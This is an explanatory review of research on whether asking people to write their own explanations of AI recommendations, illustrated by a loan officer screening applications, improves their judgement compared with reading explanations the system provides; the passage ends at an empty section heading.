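# Effects of self-generated explanations on human reasoning about AI decisions

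## What it means to explain an AI decision yourself

A self-generated explanation of an AI decision is one that a person produces, in writing, speech or thought, whereas a provided explanation comes from the AI system or its designers. Both matter because many organisations let an AI system recommend decisions but leave the final say to a person, who needs some way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The usual approach has been to provide explanations. A less studied alternative is to ask people to produce their own, in the hope that explaining will make them think.

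Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications. An applicant asks for $20,000, the system recommends refusal, and a loan officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The bank can show her the system's reasons, such as that the amount is high for the applicant's income and that he has changed jobs twice in a year. Or it can withhold the reasons and have her write, before the decision goes through, why refusing him is right or wrong. She may see the same application form either way, but only the second option requires her to connect the facts on it to the refusal herself.

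In machine-learning papers, "self-explanation" can also mean a model's account of its own output. For the loan officer, that account is still a provided explanation.

### Explaining the answer and explaining the system

A loan officer who explains an AI's recommendation to refuse a loan can explain either the answer or the system. If she explains the answer, she says why refusal is correct or incorrect, for example why the applicant would or would not repay. If she explains the system, she says what led it to recommend refusal, whether or not refusal is correct.

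| | The officer reads it | The officer writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the answer | "Borrowers with this much debt often miss payments." | "He won't keep up, because the instalments would take half his pay." |
| Explaining the system | "The amount requested counted most towards refusal." | "I think it reacted to the two job changes." |

A loan officer can correctly explain why an applicant is a bad risk but be wrong about why the system refused him. The system might refuse a man who would have defaulted, but base the refusal on a postcode that has no bearing on his finances. If the officer attributes the refusal to his debts, her account of them would be sound, but her belief that the system used them would be false.

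Many techniques in explainable AI, the field that develops explanations to give to users, describe the system. A feature-attribution display, for instance, lists how far each input pushed the prediction one way or the other. A loan officer can learn from it that the loan amount counted heavily, but she has to judge from her own knowledge of lending whether it should have. If she instead writes her own explanation of the system, she can only guess how it works unless she has watched it handle other applications.

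### Causal, counterfactual and semi-factual statements

A causal explanation states what brought about an outcome, such as "the system refused the loan because the amount was high." A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome, such as "the system would have approved a loan of $12,000." A semi-factual explanation states that the outcome would have been the same despite a change, such as "the system would have refused even at $18,000." The last two examples can both be true if the cut-off lies between the two amounts, and a loan officer who has both knows more about the system than one who has heard only that the amount was high.

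Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes counterfactual explanations in machine learning as small hypothetical changes to a model's input that would lead to a different output. Haag groups these with "anchor" explanations, which identify changes that would not affect the output and are therefore similar to semi-factuals. Both kinds of explanation are statements about the system. People also make counterfactual statements about the world, such as "he would have repaid $12,000", and probing the model can't establish whether that statement is true.

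### Fast and slow thinking, and what sets off the slow kind

Researchers who hope that explaining an AI decision makes people think harder need to say what thinking harder consists of. They usually draw on dual-process theory, which separates quick intuition from slower reflection. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) calls these System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich, in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), prefer Type 1 and Type 2, because "system" suggests two fixed places in the brain, whereas many different processes produce intuitions.

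Evans and Stanovich define the types narrowly. Type 1 thinking runs by itself once something triggers it and makes little demand on working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 thinking depends on working memory and makes cognitive decoupling possible, which is the ability to keep suppositions separate from beliefs. The officer needs this ability when she asks what would happen if the applicant lost his job, because she must reason about an imagined applicant without confusing him with the real one. Speed, consciousness and correctness typically accompany one type or the other but don't define either. Evans and Stanovich list as a fallacy the idea that errors always come from Type 1 thinking and that Type 2 thinking always produces the right answers.

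Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich share a "default-interventionist" view of how the types interact, in which intuition produces an answer at once and reflection may or may not intervene. Evans and Stanovich expect reflection to intervene when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine. People who feel that their first answer is right spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Kahneman and Shane Frederick described a related tendency, attribute substitution, in which people judge something easy in place of something hard. Instead of judging whether this man will repay, the officer might judge whether the recommendation looks like the sort the system usually gets right. On this view, requiring a written reason is a way to prompt Type 2 thinking when nothing in the case would have prompted it.

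In *The mythical number two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that nobody had shown that the features attributed to Type 1 and Type 2 thinking occur together. A process can be fast yet deliberate, or unconscious yet effortful, and if the features don't reliably occur together, there may not be two types. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues replied in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that contemporary theorists had already rejected the assumption under attack. That reply is fair to the narrow definition of Type 2 thinking, but the objection still applies to anyone who infers Type 2 thinking from a single sign, such as a manager who concludes that the officer reflected because she spent five minutes on her reasons.

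The other objection is more fundamental, because it concerns what reflection adds. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues against the belief that intuition cannot produce correct answers to hard problems. His main evidence comes from experiments in which people answer the same problem twice, first under time pressure, often while memorising something else, and then with as much time as they like. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs exactly $1 more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, although "ten cents" springs to mind. People who answer problems like this correctly the second time have typically done so the first time too. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy across a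 range of such tasks only from 62% to 52%.

He then asks how anyone knows when to start deliberating, and proposes that the trigger is a contest between intuitions. If two intuitions have strengths I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1, uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation begins once U passes a threshold. An officer with a strong pull towards refusal (0.9) and a faint one towards approval (0.2) has an uncertainty of 0.3 and will probably sign. If the pulls are 0.6 and 0.5, uncertainty is 0.9 and she will stop to think. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can read such strengths off a person, but the model suggests a second way in which a question might work. Besides ordering the officer to think, it might strengthen the weaker intuition until the two compete.

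This evidence comes from laboratory puzzles and moral and economic dilemmas, without AI advice. The experimenter can check answers to the puzzles immediately. If the loan officer approves the applicant, she will not learn for months whether he will repay, and if she refuses him, she will never learn whether he would have. The puzzles are therefore stronger evidence about when people deliberate than evidence that deliberating would improve her decisions.

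### What provided explanations have achieved

An officer can go wrong with the system in two ways. Overreliance is following its advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject it. A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. In a yes-or-no decision, let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* the rate at which people follow right advice, and *w* the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The share of correct final decisions is then

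a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If an explanation makes people agree with an AI system more often, raising agreement by *d* both when the system is right (*r*) and when it is wrong (*w*), their accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1) × *d*, where *a* is the system's accuracy. With a system that is right 70% of the time, a 10-point rise in agreement raises people's accuracy by 4 points, even though they are no better at spotting its errors. With a system that is right half the time, the same rise in agreement doesn't change their accuracy.

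In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 320 people. Each participant judged 20 profiles, deciding either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. People who read the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. Accuracy did not detectably differ between the groups (p = 0.44). The model was right about 70% of the time, so a rise in agreement spread evenly across right and wrong predictions should have improved accuracy slightly. An exploratory analysis suggests it didn't improve because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.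 GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect a different pattern.

Confidence can similarly rise without accuracy rising. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it, and could revise their answer at each stage.

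| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer accounted for all of the improvement, and the explanation only made people more confident. The sample is small, and because the explanation always came last, some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news labelling, reports a similar pattern. Confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, while agreement with the reference labels went from 47% to about 50%. Participants received the prediction and explanation together, so the prediction may have contributed as much to the rise in confidence as the explanation did.

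There are exceptions. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations did not affect confidence. More important, Cohen and colleagues also tested 80 people on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that got 60% of them right. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also read an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%, which was better than the AI. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% in the answer-only group. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, while an explanation of a visual pattern or a forecast gives them less to check. The loan decision is closer to the forecasts that Marusich and colleagues studied.

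Results vary between experiments, so a pooled estimate is useful. Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis of classification tasks. People given AI predictions and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people given only the predictions was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If participants' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points around the average, 0.09 is a gain of about one point.

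Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, including how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. Explanations produced a gain of 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he left out the high-risk studies, the pooled gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. The average hides variation, as the law school questions suggest, but a bank that adds explanations to its loan screen has no good reason to expect better decisions from that alone.

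### From giving reasons to asking for them

These results may occur because people read the AI's reasons instead of checking its decision. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that when explanations appeared, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They said they valued the explanations, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly.

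In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suspect that responsibility also shifts to the AI. They asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI set to be 50% accurate, and gave about half of them explanations. Participants who found the system more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Those who trusted it more, or held it more responsible, more often abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice. These links are correlational. Explanations raised transparency ratings, but receiving them was only weakly correlated with switching to wrong advice (0.105, within the range of chance for a sample of that size). The experiment therefore supports the suspicion but does not establish that explanations caused the errors.

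Matschak and colleagues propose two remedies: cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, and an interface that requires users to justify why they accept an explanation and change their first judgement. Their reasoning draws on older research on accountability, in which people who expected to defend a decision processed the evidence more carefully. A loan officer who must write her own reasons for a refusal cannot as easily attribute it to the machine. However, Matschak and colleagues did not test either remedy, and evidence that provided explanations disappoint does not show that self-generated ones work.

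### Four links that can fail separately

The case for asking people to explain an AI decision themselves depends on four steps: the question prompts effort, the effort produces alternatives to the recommendation, the alternatives expose errors, and the person acts on those errors. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A designer who finds no improvement in decisions therefore needs to know which step failed. The evidence on the individual steps comes mostly from reasoning tasks without AI advice, so it shows how they can fail but gives little indication of how often they would fail at the bank.

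Prompting effort is difficult because the officer can fill in the box without it. She can write "Amount too high for income" in a few seconds, and if the refusal already feels right, she has little reason to think further. According to De Neys's findings, effort is also sometimes unnecessary. An experienced officer's first impression may be correct, in which case writing an explanation takes time and could even lead her to abandon a correct judgment.

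A loan officer who makes an effort to explain an AI's recommendation may use that effort to defend it. De Neys counts justification among the ordinary uses of deliberation, along with suppressing an intuition and working out a new answer. A classic card puzzle shows how convincing such justifications can look. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and people must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, which about one person in ten gets right. Many choose A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. Evans and Stanovich report that when these people are asked for their reasons, they cite the logic of the task, and they know of no participant who gave the matching as the reason. The officer could likewise write a careful paragraph about an applicant's debt and income when her only real reason for refusing the loan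 was that the AI recommended it.

Even when people explaining an AI decision think of alternatives, these help reveal an error only if they are relevant to it. A loan officer could reasonably consider that the system would have approved $12,000, but this doesn't show whether refusing $20,000 was a mistake. Considering that the applicant's second job change was a promotion might reveal a mistake, but only if the officer knows about the promotion or thinks to ask.

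Noticing a problem does not always lead people to correct it. De Neys reviews experiments in which people who give the tempting wrong answer take longer and feel less confident than they do on matched problems where the tempting answer is correct. Some studies have not found this, but the usual result suggests that people often sense that something is wrong and still give the wrong answer. The loan officer has further reasons to accept a decision she doubts. If she overrules the system, the loan becomes her decision, and the bank's records would show a default but not that an applicant had been wrongly refused.

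## Deciding what the explanation is for: learning the system or finding gaps in understanding

A bank might ask its loan officer to explain an AI system's refusals so that she learns how the system behaves and, after a few hundred applications, knows which refusals to distrust. Or it may want her to discover, on a single application, that she understands the refusal less well than she thought. These aims call for different questions. To learn the system, she has to explain its refusals and find out whether she was right, whereas she can discover a gap just by trying to explain, and an attempt she can't finish may help her more than a fluent one.

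Research on explaining as a way to learn comes almost entirely from classrooms and laboratory learning tasks. Several experiments on using explanation to find gaps in understanding did involve AI systems, but the experimenters mostly asked people how well they felt they understood a decision-maker and seldom tested whether they could judge its decisions.

### Explaining in order to learn

Psychologists call the benefit of explaining material to oneself the self-explanation effect. Michelene Chi and colleagues described it in 1989, after asking students to think aloud while they studied worked examples in mechanics. Worked examples often leave out the reasons for their steps, and the students who later solved more problems had supplied more of those reasons themselves. This could mean only that more able students explain more, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues prompted 14 eighth-grade pupils to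 explain each line of a text about the circulatory system, while 10 others read the text twice. The prompted pupils learned more, but they also spent almost twice as long on the text, roughly an extra hour. Pupils who needed more time could return for a second session, which may also have helped, because people remember more when they space out their study.

In 2018, Bisra and colleagues pooled 69 comparisons from 64 research reports, covering 5,917 learners. Learners prompted or instructed to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who weren't (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). Haag found an effect of only 0.09 from adding explanations to AI predictions, but the two numbers aren't comparable because Bisra and colleagues pooled tests of what people had learned, whereas Haag pooled decisions people made with the AI's advice in front of them.

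For a bank choosing between providing reasons and asking for them, the relevant comparison is between reading an explanation and producing one. Self-explainers were 0.67 ahead of learners who received no extra explanation, but only 0.35 ahead of learners who received a written explanation of the same points, so reading seems to have delivered about half of the benefit. Some of the advantage may also come from spending more time on the material. The advantage was 0.72 in studies where explaining took longer than the alternative and 0.41 where it took about as long, although this difference could be due to chance. When McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2013) gave some schoolchildren extra mathematics problems to fill the time that others spent explaining, the two groups did about equally well.

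The benefit also varied with what learners had to explain. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, lists these effects from the meta-analysis:

| What learners had to do | Effect (standard deviations) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Define or elaborate a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain a part of the material | 0.68 | 12 |
| Give reasons for someone else's decision | 0.43 | 8 |
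| Give reasons for their own decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Explain their own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

An officer who explains why the system refused an applicant is doing something close to giving reasons for someone else's decision. Asking her how carefully she checked the application would resemble the prompts in the bottom row, which had no reliable effect. Among these rows, only the difference between the first and the last was statistically reliable, so the order of the others is only suggestive.

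Researchers have proposed several ways in which explaining could produce learning. One is that explainers have to fill in what a text leaves out. A pupil who reads that a wall of muscle divides the heart into two sides may infer that it keeps blood that has been to the lungs from mixing with blood that hasn't. The 0.35 advantage over provided explanations suggests that explaining does more than prompt such inferences, since a teacher could supply them just as well. Chi has also argued that explaining repairs mental models, the working pictures people have of how something operates. A pupil who imagines blood travelling round the body in a single loop will struggle to explain a sentence about the lungs, which can expose the mistake. Similarly, if the officer believes that the system penalizes job changes, she might have to revise that belief when she tries to explain why it approved a woman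 who had held four jobs in two years.

Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo also proposed that explaining leads people to look for general patterns. In their 2010 experiments, people who explained why items might belong to a category were more likely to discover the subtle rule for membership than people who carefully described the same items.

The closest thing to an AI system in this literature is a chess program. De Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt (2007) had beginners watch a program play an endgame. One group only watched, another predicted each move, and a third predicted each move and explained why they thought the computer would make it. The group that explained later played the endgame better than the others. However, the program played well, so the reason it made a move was usually also the reason the move was good. In lending the two can differ, as when a system refuses an applicant who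 is unlikely to repay, but does so because of his postcode.

The beginners also got quick feedback, since the program's next move showed whether their prediction was right. A bank could provide the same kind of feedback by having the officer write down what she expects the system to recommend, and why, before she sees the recommendation. She could then test her explanation of the system within seconds, whereas she may have to wait a year to test her explanation of whether an applicant will repay. If the bank wants her to learn from explaining, it has good reason to ask her about the system, across a series of varied applications.

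### When the pattern has exceptions

Looking for patterns can hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder reported two experiments in which participants learned to categorise artefacts in one and people in the other. When a broad pattern fitted most but not all of the examples, prompting participants to explain made them learn the categories less well. They apparently kept looking for a rule when they would have done better to learn the exceptions one by one.

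An AI system's errors may be irregular in just this way. Suppose a system refuses 100 applicants and is wrong about 10 of them. Twenty of the applicants are self-employed, and eight of the errors are among them. The other two errors have nothing in common. An officer who tries to explain the errors will probably notice the self-employed applicants and conclude that the system handles irregular income badly. If she then overrules every refusal of a self-employed applicant, she corrects eight errors, creates 12 new ones and still misses the other two. She decides 86 of the 100 cases correctly, but would have decided 90 correctly by accepting every refusal. This invented example shows how an explanation can be partly true and still make decisions worse.

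People do form rules of this kind about loan models. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) had six people think aloud while exploring a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Some built rules from a few striking cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risks, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some assumed that if having two dependants pushed the risk one way, having none must push it the other. When they met cases that broke this assumption, they called the AI illogical. All six were free to theorise about the model, so the exercise doesn't show that explaining caused the mistakes, but it does show that a loan model with only seven inputs has enough exceptions to cause them.

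A designer could respond by asking the officer to name an application that her rule gets wrong, or by showing her one. This remedy follows from the category experiments, though Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder did not test it.

### How trying to explain exposes a gap

The second purpose relies on the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure, which later researchers have adapted for AI:

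1. **Rate.** People learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers.
2. **Explain.** They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, with each step causing the next.
3. **Rate again.** They rated their understanding of those items a second time.
4. **Answer a diagnostic question.** They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter moves from hovering to forward flight, and gave another rating.
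5. **Read an expert's account.** They compared it with what they had known and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, and lower still after the diagnostic question. After reading the expert's account, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow. Ratings fell much less for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. People know what a complete answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" looks like, but it is harder to know when an explanation of how a helicopter works is complete.

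One cause of the illusion is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* treats this as a possible case of attribute substitution, which Kahneman and Frederick described. The officer knows that the system refuses risky applicants, and may mistake this for knowing how it decides who is risky. Easy access to answers could strengthen the illusion. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

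The wording of the second step is important. An officer asked "Why did the system refuse him?" may write "because he is a bad risk", which names the system's function but doesn't expose any gaps in the officer's understanding. An officer asked to describe each step between the application form and the refusal would find it harder to answer with a label.

### The same test with a loan model

Chromik and colleagues ran an adapted version of this procedure with people with little or no technical knowledge of AI. Participants played private lenders on a website where individuals ask for loans. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a model that was 83% accurate on requests held back from training. Colours showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could load new sets of requests or invent a borrower and see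 the model's prediction.

They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked in general, which is an explanation of the system. The diagnostic stage consisted of eight questions. Six asked them to predict the model's risk estimate for a new borrower, and two asked which of three borrowers it would rate as the highest or lowest risk. Finally they saw their scores. In one study, a moderator supervised 40 participants by video call. In the other, 107 people with university degrees took part online without supervision, and began by looking at predictions without explanations. Everyone rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

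| Time of rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the provided explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Provided explanations made participants feel they understood the system better. Writing their own explanation lowered that feeling significantly only among supervised participants, 48% of whom reduced their rating. Online, 25% did so, and the average hardly changed. Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, which is consistent with the time participants spent writing: an average of 10.9 minutes for supervised participants and 6.7 for online participants. But the researchers also recruited the two groups differently, and people may rate themselves more modestly with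 a moderator on the call. No group gave a second rating without writing an explanation, so the drop among supervised participants may be partly due to being asked twice.

The test results suggest that more participants should have felt unsure. Supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and online participants 2.66, while guessing would have produced 1.86. Yet before seeing their scores, both groups rated themselves slightly above 4, the level at which people think they know the relative importance of each feature. Online participants were, on average, more confident about their predictions than supervised participants, although their errors were larger. Seeing their scores finally lowered ratings in both groups, with 67% of online participants and 45% of supervised participants marking themselves down.

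Bank officers who work quickly and alone would probably resemble the online group. They could write a paragraph about the system, feel as sure as before and still be wrong. If the bank wants them to notice gaps in their understanding, it would do better to have them make a few predictions after writing the paragraph and then show them how they did. It is unknown whether writing the paragraph improved anyone's predictions, because all the participants wrote one.

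### Why people feel they understand a judge better than an algorithm

Trying to explain how decisions are made reduces people's sense of understanding more for human decision-makers than for algorithms. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, reported five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, people rated how well they understood the way a doctor, or an algorithm, examines skin scans for cancer, then tried to explain it and rated themselves again. Ratings fell more for the doctor, showing that people had overestimated how much they knew about doctors in particular.

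*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) extended the finding to criminal justice, recruitment and the diagnosis of arthritis, with about 400 people in each experiment. One group rated their understanding immediately, and another tried to explain the process first. The instructions told people to write "GAP" wherever they did not know or could not explain something.

| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining | Rating after explaining | Difference |
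|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm predicting reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Recruitment algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Diagnostic algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Each person gave only one rating, so these differences can't come from asking the same question twice. They do depend heavily on the starting point, because people began with a much higher opinion of their understanding of humans, and that opinion could drop further.

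Bonezzi and colleagues explain the high starting point by projection. When asked how a judge assesses a defendant, people think about how they would do it and assume that the judge does something similar. They do this less with an algorithm because it seems less like them. To test this, the researchers told some people that ordinary people find it easy to predict who will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Before explaining, the first group rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 on average, compared with 3.76 for the second. Ratings for the algorithm barely differed, at 3.96 and 3.99. After people tried to explain, all four averages fell to between 3.08 and 3.29.

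Another experiment tested the role of projection by trying to reduce it. When people first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, the drop in their ratings of understanding after explaining shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. The same exercise with an algorithm made no reliable difference. Bonezzi and colleagues regard projection as one cause among several, since some of the illusion remained.

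These experiments concern people who have no information about how the decision-maker works, whereas the loan officer has handled the system's recommendations for months and knows a good deal about lending. Her expertise might make her more cautious, or it might give her more knowledge to project onto the system. The algorithms in the experiments were also impersonal. A system that discusses an application in fluent prose may seem more like a colleague, and if people project more onto things that seem similar to them, they may overrate their understanding of it much as they overrate their understanding of a judge. This prediction follows from the theory, but the 2021 and 2022 experiments did not test it.

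### What felt understanding does to the use of AI

Cadario and colleagues also showed that the illusion affects people's choices. Because people believed they understood doctors better than algorithms, they were more reluctant to use an algorithm for a diagnosis. The researchers then gave some people a short illustrated account of how the diagnosis works. In one experiment, this raised felt understanding of the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71 on a seven-point scale, and willingness to use it from 4.61 to 5.31, level with willingness to use a doctor. In another, it reduced the preference for a doctor from 1.08 points to 0.58. People clicked a Google advertisement for a skin cancer app 6.4% of the time when it mentioned that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones, and 3.3% when it did not.

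The researchers supplied the explanation in these experiments on willingness, so the results show that a provided explanation can make people readier to use AI, but not what happens when people produce their own. The ratings suggest that self-generated explanations might work in two directions. A patient who tries to explain how her doctor reaches a diagnosis may lose some of her reason for preferring the doctor, but if she tries to explain the algorithm, she may trust it slightly less. In a further experiment on recruitment, Bonezzi and colleagues found that illusory understanding increased trust in human decisions over algorithmic ones. They add that projection could also have the opposite effect, since someone who suspects himself of favouring people of his own background may expect a recruiter to do the same and prefer the algorithm.

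Greater willingness to use a good diagnostic tool is useful if people would otherwise ignore it, but it is different from being able to tell when the tool is right or wrong. People who clicked on the advertisement had learned one sentence about how the app works and nothing about when it fails.

### Whether doubt improves judgement

Explaining a decision may make people less sure that they understand it, but there is reason to doubt that they will then think about it more carefully, or that more careful thought will help them judge it better.

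The doubt may have little to do with the thing explained. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people rate their understanding of six things, explain one and rate all six again. After trying to explain a zip, people also felt that they understood helicopters and speedometers less well. In a second experiment, with 327 people, a comparison group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings still fell about half as much as the explainers' ratings. In a third experiment, which mixed devices with snow, earthquakes and economic policy, people who explained speedometers felt that they understood speedometers better and everything else worse. An officer who gives a lower rating might likewise just feel more ignorant in general, so the rating would not show that she had found a gap in her understanding of this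 refusal.

Doubt may also leave opinions unchanged. In 2013, Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman reported that people who explained how a political policy would work became more moderate about it. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to reproduce this in three preregistered studies. Their participants reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions became no less extreme. These studies are the closest available test of whether doubt changes judgement. A loan officer is less attached to a refusal than a voter is to a tax policy, so she may be easier to sway, but she also has a queue of applications and can simply accept the AI's recommendation.

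When doubt does change people's opinions, it may shift them towards the views of whoever seems to know better. Meyers and colleagues describe their experiments from 2020, in which people read what professional economists, or members of the public, thought about an economic issue. Those who had first failed to explain how the issue worked revised their opinions more towards the economists than towards the public. The same happened when they had tried to explain something irrelevant, such as how a helicopter takes off. Deferring to economists on economics is sensible, but an officer who has just failed to explain a refusal may see the AI system as the expert. She would then be more likely to accept the refusal, even when it is wrong, and an exercise that the bank introduced to reduce overreliance would increase it. No experiment described here has tested this with an AI adviser.

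She might instead doubt the system more than herself. Neither response helps her tell right advice from wrong unless it is stronger when the system is wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, following both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points less often would lower her accuracy by 8 points. Following both 10 points more often would raise her accuracy by 8 points, but she would catch fewer of the system's errors.

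A large fall in felt understanding also does not show that Type 2 thinking took place. Gaviria and Corredor asked 255 students to rate and explain historical events. Some students had to give their first ratings under time pressure while remembering patterns and syllables, which should have hindered Type 2 thinking but had no direct effect on the size of the illusion. In exploratory analyses, students who scored higher on analytical thinking showed a smaller illusion, presumably because their first ratings were more realistic. An officer who reflects before she rates herself may therefore start at 3 and stay there, while a careless colleague drops from 6 to 3. A bank that judged its question by the average fall would conclude that the question had worked better on the colleague.

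Doubt can help with a particular refusal only if it concerns something the officer can check. The "GAP" instruction that Bonezzi and colleagues used is promising for this, although they included it to measure felt understanding, not to improve decisions. The officer could explain how the facts on the form lead to a refusal and mark each step she can't supply. If she can't say why the second job change counts against the applicant, she can phone him and learn that it was a promotion. The bank could then check whether the refusals she marked were mistaken more often than those she didn't. If she marks a gap in 30% of the correct refusals and 30% of the mistaken ones, her gaps reflect her knowledge of lending or of the system, but they don't help her find the system's errors.

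## Choosing whether to ask why a decision is right, why it is wrong, or both

Before a loan officer can find gaps in an explanation, the bank has to decide whether to ask her why the system's refusal is right, why it is wrong, or both. She would use the same application form to answer each question, but she would probably look for different facts on it and might form different beliefs about the applicant. The bank has this choice only when it asks her to explain the system's answer rather than the system itself.

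Psychologists have studied the effect of asking one-sided questions since the 1970s, mostly by having people explain possible events, such as an election result or a football score. These experiments did not involve AI advice. Most measured how far explaining shifted people's opinions and had no correct answer to compare those opinions with. They therefore provide fairly clear evidence of how a one-sided question affects belief, but only weak evidence about whether a better question would lead to better decisions.

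### Why explaining something makes it seem likelier

In 1977, Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain in writing why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) recounts that participants who had explained an event thought it more likely to happen, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Later researchers found the same effect with elections, sports and people's own performance. For example, people who explained why they might succeed at solving anagrams became more confident that they would.

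The officer could likewise come to believe a refusal is right just by explaining it. If the bank always asks her why the system is right, she will give reasons for its mistaken refusals as well as its correct ones.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it is true, then assess how well it accounts for the evidence. The assumption affects how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh it, so they neglect other possibilities and become more confident in the claim.

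This could mislead the officer. Suppose that 30% of borrowers who default had changed jobs twice in the year before they applied, and so had 30% of borrowers who repay. The applicant's job changes are then consistent with a future default, but they don't help predict whether he will default. The officer would realise this only if she also considered how common such job changes are among borrowers who repay, and she has no reason to do that while explaining why the refusal is right.

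Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, offered a simpler account. People think an event is more likely once they find it easier to imagine, whether or not they have worked out what would cause it. Carroll tested this by asking 97 students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election, and Hirt and Markman count the result among the demonstrations of the effect. If Carroll is right, the officer may start to favour refusal as soon as the recommendation makes her picture a default, before anyone asks her to write anything.

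### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

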